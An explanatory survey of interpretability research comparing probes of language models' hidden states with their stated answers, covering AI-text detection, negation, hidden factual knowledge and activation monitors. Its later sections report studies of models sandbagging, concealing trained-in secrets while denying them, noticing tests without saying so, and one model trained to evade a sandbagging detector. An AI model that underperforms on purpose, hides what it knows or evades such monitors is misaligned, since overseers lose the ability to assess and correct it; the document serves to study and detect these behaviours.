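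A matching concept is not always good support for the decoder's answer. The researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself when it refused harmful requests. The decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time, whereas Llama usually cites the user's safety. A concept related to legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases, and the researchers treat this as independent support for the decoder's answer. But the concept's description also mentions full stops, so it might be active in many ordinary sentences. Checking how often it is active on harmless requests would show whether it is related to refusing.

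Another of the decoder's surprising answers has stronger support. When Llama wrongly judged 9.11 to be greater than 9.9, the decoder's output mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90% of cases. This reading agrees with an earlier study, cited in the paper, in which suppressing Llama's date-related neurons corrected the mistake.

### Descriptions without a question

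LatentQA decoders learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid this requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe a hidden state h in words and another to rebuild it from the description alone. If the second copy produces ĥ, and h̄ is the average hidden state, the quality of the reconstruction is:

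1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always producing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their descriptions mentioned users' traits, such as gender and occupation, when a reader could infer them from the text.

The method helped explain a mistaken assumption in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user to be a native Russian speaker, and they referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian reply. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.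 A linear probe trained to identify users' real first languages could have identified this user's correctly without detecting the model's mistaken assumption.

The descriptions can also contain false details. For example, a description might name a king when the text is about his dynasty but never mentions him. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the hidden state, and a wrong detail that fits the theme may help almost as much as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

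The researchers also tested whether they could change Claude's output by editing the description of its hidden state. They used a poem in which Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the hidden state from it, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

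In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic is nevertheless putting more effort into reading hidden states. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. If this continues, people will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states.

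## Judging who wrote a text: answers that run against the hidden state

When Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic question, a new cut-off on its logit margins corrected most of its errors. Jochen Laubrock's *Represented but misread* tested whether small open-weight models could tell if a person or an AI had written a German text. Linear probes on the models' hidden states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' logits often ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, which no cut-off can correct. Post-training made this ranking worse on average, although it greatly improved the models' answers about whether statements containing "not" were true.

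### Three sets of German texts

The first set contains 300 chat messages, some by students and the rest by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the same topics. All are cut to 25 words. The second has 103 segments of newspaper articles by a local journalist or GPT-5.4, and the third has 238 summaries of textbook chapters, half of them by ChatGPT.

Laubrock can't share these texts. The students haven't agreed to publication, the newspaper articles are confidential, and the human summaries are under copyright. Other researchers therefore can't repeat this part of the study, but the models are unlikely to have seen the chats or articles in training.

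The six base models have 4 to 12 billion parameters and belong to the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families. Each base model and its post-trained version had to answer "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). The score for a text is the log-probability of "KI" minus that of "Mensch", averaged over both orders of the options. The study's "answer" is therefore a logit margin, so reading the logits instead of the text can't close the gap between the answers and the hidden states.

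### Why a threshold cannot explain sensitivity below zero

The signal detection formulas given earlier use the share of yes answers to calculate sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion (c), the leaning towards one answer. That works poorly here, because in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Laubrock instead calculates sensitivity from how the margins rank the texts:

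d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

An AUC of 0.83 gives a d′ of 1.35, an AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and an AUC below 0.5 gives a negative d′.

| Author | Margin for "AI" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −4 | human |
| Person | −3 | human |
| AI | −2 | human |
| Person | −1 | human |

The AI text has the higher margin in only one of the four possible pairs of an AI text and a human text. The AUC is therefore 0.25, and d′ is −0.95. Moving the threshold changes the answers and the criterion but not the order of the margins, so d′ stays the same. No threshold gets more than two of these four texts right. Flipping the sign of the margins would help, as with the reversed letters in the logic test, and would raise the AUC here to 0.75.

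### Good probes and backward answers

Laubrock trained linear probes on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and tested them on texts from sources not used in training. The table compares the probes' median sensitivity with that of the models' answers and of a classifier that uses only word frequencies.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Chats | Newspaper | Textbooks |
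|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 1.7 | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Linear probes | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Base models' answers | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Post-trained models' answers | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The post-trained Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 (an AUC of 0.24) on the newspaper segments. The post-trained Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.81 on the chats.

An analysis of the chats suggests why the ranking was backwards. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI. But in these chats the students used more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suggests the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal. This is plausible, since older assistants did write more formally, but the study doesn't test it directly.

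Larger models had trouble with the chats too. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of the messages it had written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so a bad threshold explains much of its failure. The ratings from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC of only 0.20 to 0.34, which means it tended to rate its own messages lower than the others.

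Recent models do well on longer English texts. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could tell human texts from AI texts, with a typical target length of 150 to 300 words. Models from 2026 averaged 93.7% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for models from 2023 and early 2024. The oldest models labeled nearly every text human, while the next generation too often labeled human texts as AI-written. The two studies differ in language, text length, writing style and model size, so comparing them doesn't show which difference causes the reversed ranking.

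### What post-training changed

To isolate the effect of post-training, Laubrock gave each base model and its post-trained version the same plain prompt. Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. A drop of that size would lower the AUC of a model at chance from 0.50 to about 0.41.

The loss was quite uneven. All six model families declined, but OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 declined only slightly. The loss averaged 0.29 across three wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type declined with every wording.

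In models with released intermediate versions, most of the loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example conversations. On the textbook summaries, this stage lowered Apertus from 0.43 to −0.04 and OLMo 2 from −0.12 to −0.50. Later stages changed little. Sharper probabilities, such as those of the instruction-tuned models in the vote study, can't explain the loss, because multiplying every margin by the same positive number preserves the order of the margins.

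Post-training also changed how strongly the models reacted to being told what share of the texts were by an AI. If the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, the odds that a text is by an AI rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge would raise every margin by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models raised theirs too little, by 0.18 to 1.40 on average, and five of the six post-trained models raised theirs too much, by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this larger increase arises because the post-trained models' margins are more extreme in general.

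### Do the probes show that the models know?

Word frequencies separated the texts at least as well as the probes did. On the chats, a probe on the average of the tokens' input vectors, before any layer had processed them, did about as well as probes on deep layers. The hidden states therefore contain clues that can be counted in the text, which is a much weaker finding than that the model has hidden knowledge of who wrote it.

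A model could also register these clues without having learned which of them point to an AI. Its hidden states might reflect that a message has many verbs, while the probe learns from the labels that many verbs mean AI in this collection. Which clues point to an AI does change between collections. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chats, the probes also ranked the messages backwards, with a median d′ of about −0.5 for the Gemma models. Like those probes, the models may answer by a rule that works for other texts but is wrong for chats.

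Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt partly supplied the missing rule. They reliably raised sensitivity in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. But even with the examples, the post-trained models did worse than their base versions in all five comparisons.

How well word frequencies can replace a probe depends on the task. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word frequencies came within 0.01 to 0.08 AUC of probes at detecting sycophantic replies, which tell users what they want to hear. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 from word patterns alone for toxic language and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Word patterns did worse on sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" is praise despite containing the word "bad". In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions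 with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-frequency classifier did significantly worse than a probe.

### Statements with "not" in them

A task that requires facts about the world is a better test of knowledge. Laubrock used 748 pairs of public statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. To judge this statement, a model has to know where Bokaro is and combine that with the "not". Probes on all six base models reached the highest d′ the test could measure, 4.54, a score that word frequencies could hardly produce.

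| Sensitivity of the answers | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training greatly improved the answers of the four models that had done poorly, while the probes stayed at or near the maximum. Qwen3's answers had no room to improve, and OLMo 3's got slightly worse. The results for the base Gemma models are less certain because these models put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on the two answer words.

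The base version of Apertus apparently ignored the "not" in negated statements. Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated ones, where it had a d′ of −1.43. The probe had learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, but a matching pair makes a negated statement false. After the model's supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe had a d′ of +3.05. The study didn't check whether the model's answers varied with the probe's output from one statement to the next.

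The training data may explain why post-training helped with one task and hurt the other. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contain 2,685 requests to judge whether something is true or false, but Laubrock's keyword search found none to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. This is only a correlation, and the search could have missed requests with unusual wording.

Post-training seems to help models recognise their own writing. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, checked whether "Yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after a human one, a comparison that a general leaning towards yes doesn't affect. The chat model was right 52% to 66% of the time, significantly above chance on three of four sets of texts, while the base model stayed near 50%. Post-training exposes a model to its own style,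 which may help it recognise its own texts without teaching it how other AI systems write.

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that three post-trained models averaged only 39% to 49% accuracy when asked whether they had written a single text. Editing the hidden states raised this to between 66% and 88%. But the method first classifies the text by comparing its hidden state with labelled examples, then pushes the model towards the matching answer. The improvement therefore shows how well the classifier works, rather than what the model can report unaided.

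### Swapping layers and hidden states

Post-training changed the answer, but the probes don't show where inside a model this happened. Laubrock looked for the change using two kinds of transplant between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

**Model stitching** combines layers from a base model and its fine-tuned version. For example, the prompt goes through the first eight layers of the base model, and the resulting hidden states go through the remaining 24 layers of the fine-tuned version. The two versions are compatible because they have the same architecture and started from the same weights. The table shows the results for Apertus on the textbook summaries.

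| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The first eight layers determined the result, though the upper layers would have done so if fine-tuning had only changed how the last layers turn a finished judgement into a word. But both mixtures gave results outside the range of the two original models, so combining layers itself has some effect. For the negated statements, the important layers were mostly 9 to 16.

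**Activation patching** replaces hidden states only at chosen tokens. Laubrock ran one version on a prompt and saved its hidden states after a given layer. Laubrock then ran the other version on the same prompt, replaced its hidden states at the chosen tokens with the saved ones, and let it finish the computation from there.

After layer 16, giving the fine-tuned Apertus the base model's hidden states for the summary changed d′ only slightly, from −0.04 to −0.11. Giving it the base model's states for the question and answer cue after the summary raised d′ to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. The reverse swap lowered the base model's d′ to −0.42. So by the middle of the network, the difference between the versions was in the hidden states for the question and answer cue. In earlier layers, the summary's hidden states carried part of the difference in Apertus but not in OLMo 2.

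The negated statements gave a different result for OLMo 2. Pasting the fine-tuned model's hidden states for the statement alone into the base model after layer 12 gave it 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new encoding. So post-training can change the information itself as well as how the model reads it. However, patching shows only where the difference is at a given layer, and an earlier computation at other tokens may have produced it.

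### A direction that pushes the wrong way

Laubrock also steered the models along the direction that separates AI texts from human ones. In six of 17 tests, pushing the hidden state towards the AI texts made the model favour "human", and the effect was larger than for nearly all the control directions. This result adds little evidence beyond the backward rankings, because Laubrock took the direction from the token where the model forms its answer. If AI texts already produce lower margins at that token, moving a text's hidden state towards theirs should lower its margin too.

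*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports the same reversal in the text that models write. The researchers looked for directions in the outputs of attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part. Some directions detected a concept with a high AUC but consistently suppressed it when added. Identifying these directions and reversing their sign improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. So even a very accurate probe doesn't show which way its direction will push the model's behaviour.

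### Two thousand labelled judgements

Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations to test whether training data can set the direction of the readout. Some versions of the training data also included 1,994 judgements of who had written a German news text, with labels that were correct in one version and random in another.

| Sensitivity (d′) after fine-tuning | No judgements | Random labels | Correct labels |
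|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Fine-tuning on about 2,000 correct labels made the answers accurate on similar news texts and more accurate on newspaper segments and textbook summaries from other AI models. But the same training pushed the answers on the chats below chance. A probe trained on the chats still separated them by author about as well as before, so the fine-tuning hadn't erased the information the probe used. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task, judging whether a text was about politics, business or society, had almost no effect on the answers for any of the three original sets.

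The reversal on the chats fits the idea that the model had learned a rule for news and was applying it where it didn't hold. Laubrock tested this by scoring every chat message with a probe trained on news in the base model. The answers of the model trained on correct labels had a rank correlation of 0.68 with these scores, compared with 0.04 for the model trained on random labels. Classifiers that counted words or short letter sequences in the same news texts correlated less strongly with the answers, at 0.32 and 0.43. The probe therefore detected something beyond word counts that the model's answers could come to follow after a little training. Its correlation with the answers is better evidence about the model than its accuracy alone.

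The experiment doesn't explain why OLMo 2's original post-training made its judgements worse. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone, about 2% of the original data, did not reproduce that decline.

### A readout that develops during pretraining

A model can also learn, before any post-training, to report what its hidden states contain. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) followed this learning in OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have released versions from throughout its training.

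Each prompt lists nine short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." While the model processes them, the researchers add a vector to the hidden states of one sentence, without changing its words. The vector is four times as long as a typical hidden state. The prompt then asks which sentence was altered, and the researchers take the digit from 1 to 9 with the highest logit as the model's answer. A linear probe also predicts which sentence was altered, using the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

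After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The information was easy to decode almost from the start, before the model could report it.

The early gap doesn't necessarily mean the model was concealing knowledge. This early in training, it may not understand the question, and each probe learned from 288 labelled trials while the model was given none. The probe was right 37.2% of the time before the model's training began, compared with 11.3% when Rubin and colleagues shuffled the labels. An untrained model has no knowledge to conceal, but its attention still carries traces of the added vector to later tokens, where a probe can detect them.

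The size of the gap also depended on where the researchers added the vector. When they added it a few layers later, the score for the finished base model's own answers fell from 89.6% to 37.7%, while the probe still scored 83.1%. Rubin and colleagues chose their main setting after seeing results for many others, partly because the finished model answered best there. A typical gap may therefore be larger than the one they highlight.

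## Factual questions a model can answer internally but not in words

Most tests so far put all the information the model needed in the prompt, such as premises, a viewing history or a conversation. A question like "Which company makes the Volvo B58?" depends instead on facts the model stored during training. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that models store more facts than they express. In three models, linear probes ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better than any tested score based on token probabilities, by 40% on average.

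Villuri and colleagues found that simple features of a written answer can predict its correctness as well as a linear probe does, which is the strongest challenge to claims of this kind. Their criticism applies only partly to *Inside-Out*, which compares given answers to the same question.

### Knowledge as a share of answer pairs

A single reply is a crude test of whether a model has stored a fact. The model might guess correctly, or it might give the right answer a high probability and still write another one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore look at many possible answers to the same question. They form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

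K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

If every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, K is 1. K works like an AUC for one question, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success.

K depends on where the scores come from. The study includes three external scores, which use only token probabilities. The first multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens to get the probability that the model writes that answer. The second adjusts this product for the answer's length. The third is a form of logit probing, in which the prompt shows a proposed answer and the score is the probability that the model labels it correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and the answer. Under the study's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly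 higher average K than every external score.

The table shows real scores from Gemma 2 9B for the question about the B58, a Volvo bus that shares its name with a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "correct" | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
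| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than any wrong answer except "BMW", but less likely to write "Volvo Buses" than any of the four, so three pairs are in the right order and K is 3/8. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly. But K measures only the order, and the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than 0.5, so with the usual cut-off it would reject all six answers.

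### The gap in three models

The study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it was not among them. They used another model, Qwen2.5 14B, to judge which answers were correct.

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing the model's answer to each with one wrong answer. If they had included questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to recognise easy questions instead of correct answers.

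The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its lead over the best external score averaged 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. A random order gets a K of about 0.50. The best external score was always the probability of "correct", which means the models were better at judging an answer than at producing it.

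A threshold offset can't explain this gap, because it doesn't change the order of the answers, but other weaknesses in the external scores could contribute to it. The prompt for judging answers used the letters A and B for "correct" and "incorrect", and in the logic experiment arbitrary letters reversed one model's ranking almost completely. The probe was also trained on two labelled answers to each of 2,000 questions, while the model judged answers without any examples. The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, and testing three with one wording each can't establish that.

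### Correct answers that never come up

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. When the researchers then added the correct answer, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. The figure fell to 7.2% when the test also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

An answer that never appears in 1,000 draws may still be possible. If the model writes it with a probability of 0.1%, it has a 37% chance of never appearing, but at 0.5% that chance falls below 1%. The model would therefore write most of these answers less than about once in 200 attempts.

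The probe improved the answers less than its rankings might suggest. Greedy decoding was right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. At least one sample was correct for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe chose a wrong answer for nearly half of the questions that had a correct sample. Adding the correct answer to the samples when it was missing would have raised accuracy to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer.

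### Detecting errors at the words of the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had earlier tested whether linear probes can detect errors in answers a model has already written. The models replied freely, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Previous probes usually read the last token of the reply or the prompt, but Orgad and colleagues found that the signal is strongest at the words that make the answer right or wrong, here "Hartford".

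| AUC for detecting errors | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from logits or probabilities | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe already predicts correctness quite well at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Part of the signal therefore concerns whether the model can answer that kind of question, not whether a particular answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that a model can detect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Ranking several answers to the same question avoids this problem.

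The probes also transferred poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained them on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most had an AUC above 0.5, but the scoring was generous because it counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7 in case the signal had reversed. The transferred probes seldom predicted correctness better than the lowest logit among the answer's tokens did. The exceptions were mostly between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific signals of correctness instead of a universal one. A probe trained on trivia is therefore a risky way to check answers about something else.

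Using a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions. The model often or usually failed on those questions, so there was a lot of room to improve.

### What the written answer gives away

If wrong answers look different from right ones, a probe can detect errors even when the model has no hidden knowledge of them. This was the case when Villuri and colleagues had models write logical conclusions. The researchers first labelled a conclusion as correct if it shared enough keywords with the right one. On new problems, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted these labels with an AUC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for the probes. Four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, did better than every probe applied just before the model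 answered.

The keyword labels were misleading. If a label marks an answer correct whenever it contains most of the words of the right conclusion, a long, rambling answer will often pass. Hidden states also reflect an answer's length, so a probe can predict the label without detecting whether the conclusion follows. Testing on new problems doesn't fix this, because long answers pass there too.

When two strong language models relabelled the answers, the share counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With the new labels, the visible features predicted correctness clearly better than the 4-billion-parameter model's probes did, under both strict and lenient definitions of correctness. Combining the visible features with the hidden states did not improve the predictions. Villuri and colleagues conclude that this kind of experiment can't show that the hidden states contain information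 about correctness, but they don't conclude that the information is absent.

Most of these problems affect error detection more than the ranking in *Inside-Out*. Each ranking compares answers to one question, so the question's difficulty can't separate them. The answers are short names, which leaves less room for fragments and rambling. The labels are also much better. In manual checks, the judge missed almost none of the correct answers, and 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were correct. Exact text matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers.

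However, in the ranking study, the researchers compare the probe only with other scores from the same model, not with a text-only baseline. In the Volvo example, a rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also rank all eight pairs correctly. They removed questions that contained the whole correct answer, but "Volvo Buses" passes that filter.

The answers added by hand raise a similar concern. They come from a database and name real people or companies, whereas a model that samples 1,000 answers may invent some. A probe that scores familiar names higher would therefore rank the added answers higher even without linking them to the question. Pairing the same answers with a different question would test this, much as removing the premises did in the logic experiment. Until someone runs that test, the size of the gap is uncertain, although such cues seem unlikely to explain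 all of Gemma's average lead of 57%.

### Whether another prompt would bring the answer out

Some of the same researchers later suggested that facts that seem hidden may only need the right context. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without reading any hidden states. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as recalled only if the model also answered four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model might know where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club.

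GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% without written or internal reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models stored but could not recall directly. A linear probe that beats a model's immediate answer may therefore be detecting something the model could have stated after reasoning. *Inside-Out* did not allow models to reason before answering.

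The definitions account for part of this gap. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 93% chance of passing each test, it would appear to have stored 99.5% of the facts and recalled only 75%. The definitions can't explain the whole result, because failures are more common for obscure facts and reversed questions, even though models recognise the answers to reversed questions just as well in multiple-choice tests.

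In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched OLMo 2's public training data and confirmed that the models had seen the relevant facts. For things named only once in that data, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% of four-option questions correctly, while a linear probe on its hidden states scored 84%. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 68% correctly, and its probe also scored 84%. Ye and colleagues warn that the two measures aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 25% accuracy but a probe score of about 50%. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the smaller model's accuracy to 63%, so it could give at least some of the answers it had missed.

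### Hiding an answer or not having one

In all of these studies, models tried to answer and failed. A model can also give wrong answers on purpose, for instance to appear less capable in a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method, the Concealed Information Test, to detect sandbagging. In the police version, an examiner mentions the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger physical reaction to the true one.

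Dingeto's version, called Probe of Internal Recognition, reads a model's hidden state at the last token of each option in a multiple-choice question. For questions the model answers correctly, it subtracts the average hidden state of the wrong options from that of the right one, then averages these differences over many questions to get a direction w. On a new question, each option's score is the dot product of its hidden state with w, and the highest-scoring option is the one the model "recognises". If the options score 0.2, 1.4, 0.1 and 0.3 and the model chooses the last, its choice scores 1.1 below the highest option, which suggests concealment.

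| Condition | Correct option has the highest score | Same measure for unknown answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B trained to sandbag | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B with abilities locked behind a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B after unlearning | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The figures are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 0.25. Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge, and it lowered the score almost to the level for questions the model had never been able to answer. The readout can therefore help distinguish a model that doesn't output an answer it still has from one that no longer has it. But other researchers have restored unlearned knowledge with a little extra training, so a low score doesn't prove that the weights have lost it.

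Someone has to know the right answers to the questions used to find w, although Dingeto describes the method as needing no labelled collection of truths. Ten questions were enough for a score of 0.82. For the models told to answer wrongly, it is easier to remove that instruction, because they then give the right answer. The method is more useful when nobody knows how to get an honest answer.

On multiple-choice questions, a control that chose answers from the options' text alone scored 0.30, compared with 0.82 for the hidden states. On free-form questions, with candidates taken from the model's own samples, the text alone scored 0.68 and the hidden states 0.74, so most of the free-form result doesn't require the hidden states.

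A model's outputs can also reveal that it is concealing answers. In the password-locked model, a detector using outputs distinguished answers the model was hiding from answers it didn't know with an AUC of 0.85. A detector using hidden states had an AUC of 0.89, and a combination of the two had 0.93. The locked model gave its wrong answers with low confidence, which made them easier to spot.

Dingeto also trained a model to evade the method. The correct option's score fell to the level seen when the model doesn't know the answer, although the model could still answer well when triggered. The method can therefore miss concealment in a model trained to evade it.

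### Models trained to keep a secret

Access to hidden states doesn't always work better than careful questioning. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, and another followed coded instructions. Versions of Gemma 2 9B gave advice suited to a woman or to a man, but denied knowing the user's gender.

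A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, had to guess the secret. It usually guessed better when shown words or concepts extracted from the secret-keeping model's hidden states than when shown only the conversation. The same kind of information from a model without the secret helped almost not at all, so the clues came mainly from the secret-keeping training.

Methods that used only text did better still, succeeding more than 90% of the time on the user's gender and the coded instructions. The hidden states helped less when the auditor asked about the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so the hidden states may contain little trace of it then. An auditor might learn more by reading them while the model gives advice that depends on the user's gender.

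For an earlier draft, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models almost entirely on examples related to the secret, which left unusually strong traces in the hidden states. After they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, reading the hidden states worked less well for the secret word. Secrets that a model picks up during ordinary training could be even harder to find.

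### Unstated awareness of being tested

Safety researchers especially want to know whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, since it may then behave better than usual. Some models mention this in their reasoning, but a model can notice without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests when asked afterwards, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Without prompting, Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. Asking afterwards is also unreliable, because the question itself may prompt the model to consider the possibility.

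To label each conversation, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its reply whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. When the model was told in the prompt that the conversation was not a test, it added the sign to less than 1% of its replies.

They then tried to predict the sign from hidden states before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words a hidden state makes more likely later on, and an Activation Oracle, a second language model that answers questions about a hidden state. The table shows the best version of each method, applied just before the model began its reasoning.

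| AUC for predicting the sign | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user chats | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning benchmark | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Prompts with cues of a test | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| **Median** | **0.661** | **0.717** | **0.632** |

Even the best linear probe was close to guessing on the last two sets, and its median is somewhat inflated because it was the best of ten. The good result on the reasoning benchmark is also doubtful evidence of awareness, because whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign there with an AUC of 0.973.

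The sign mostly appeared when a prompt looked like an exam question. It was slightly less common on prompts where the original model had written that the request seemed meant as an evaluation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether probes could detect that kind of suspicion.

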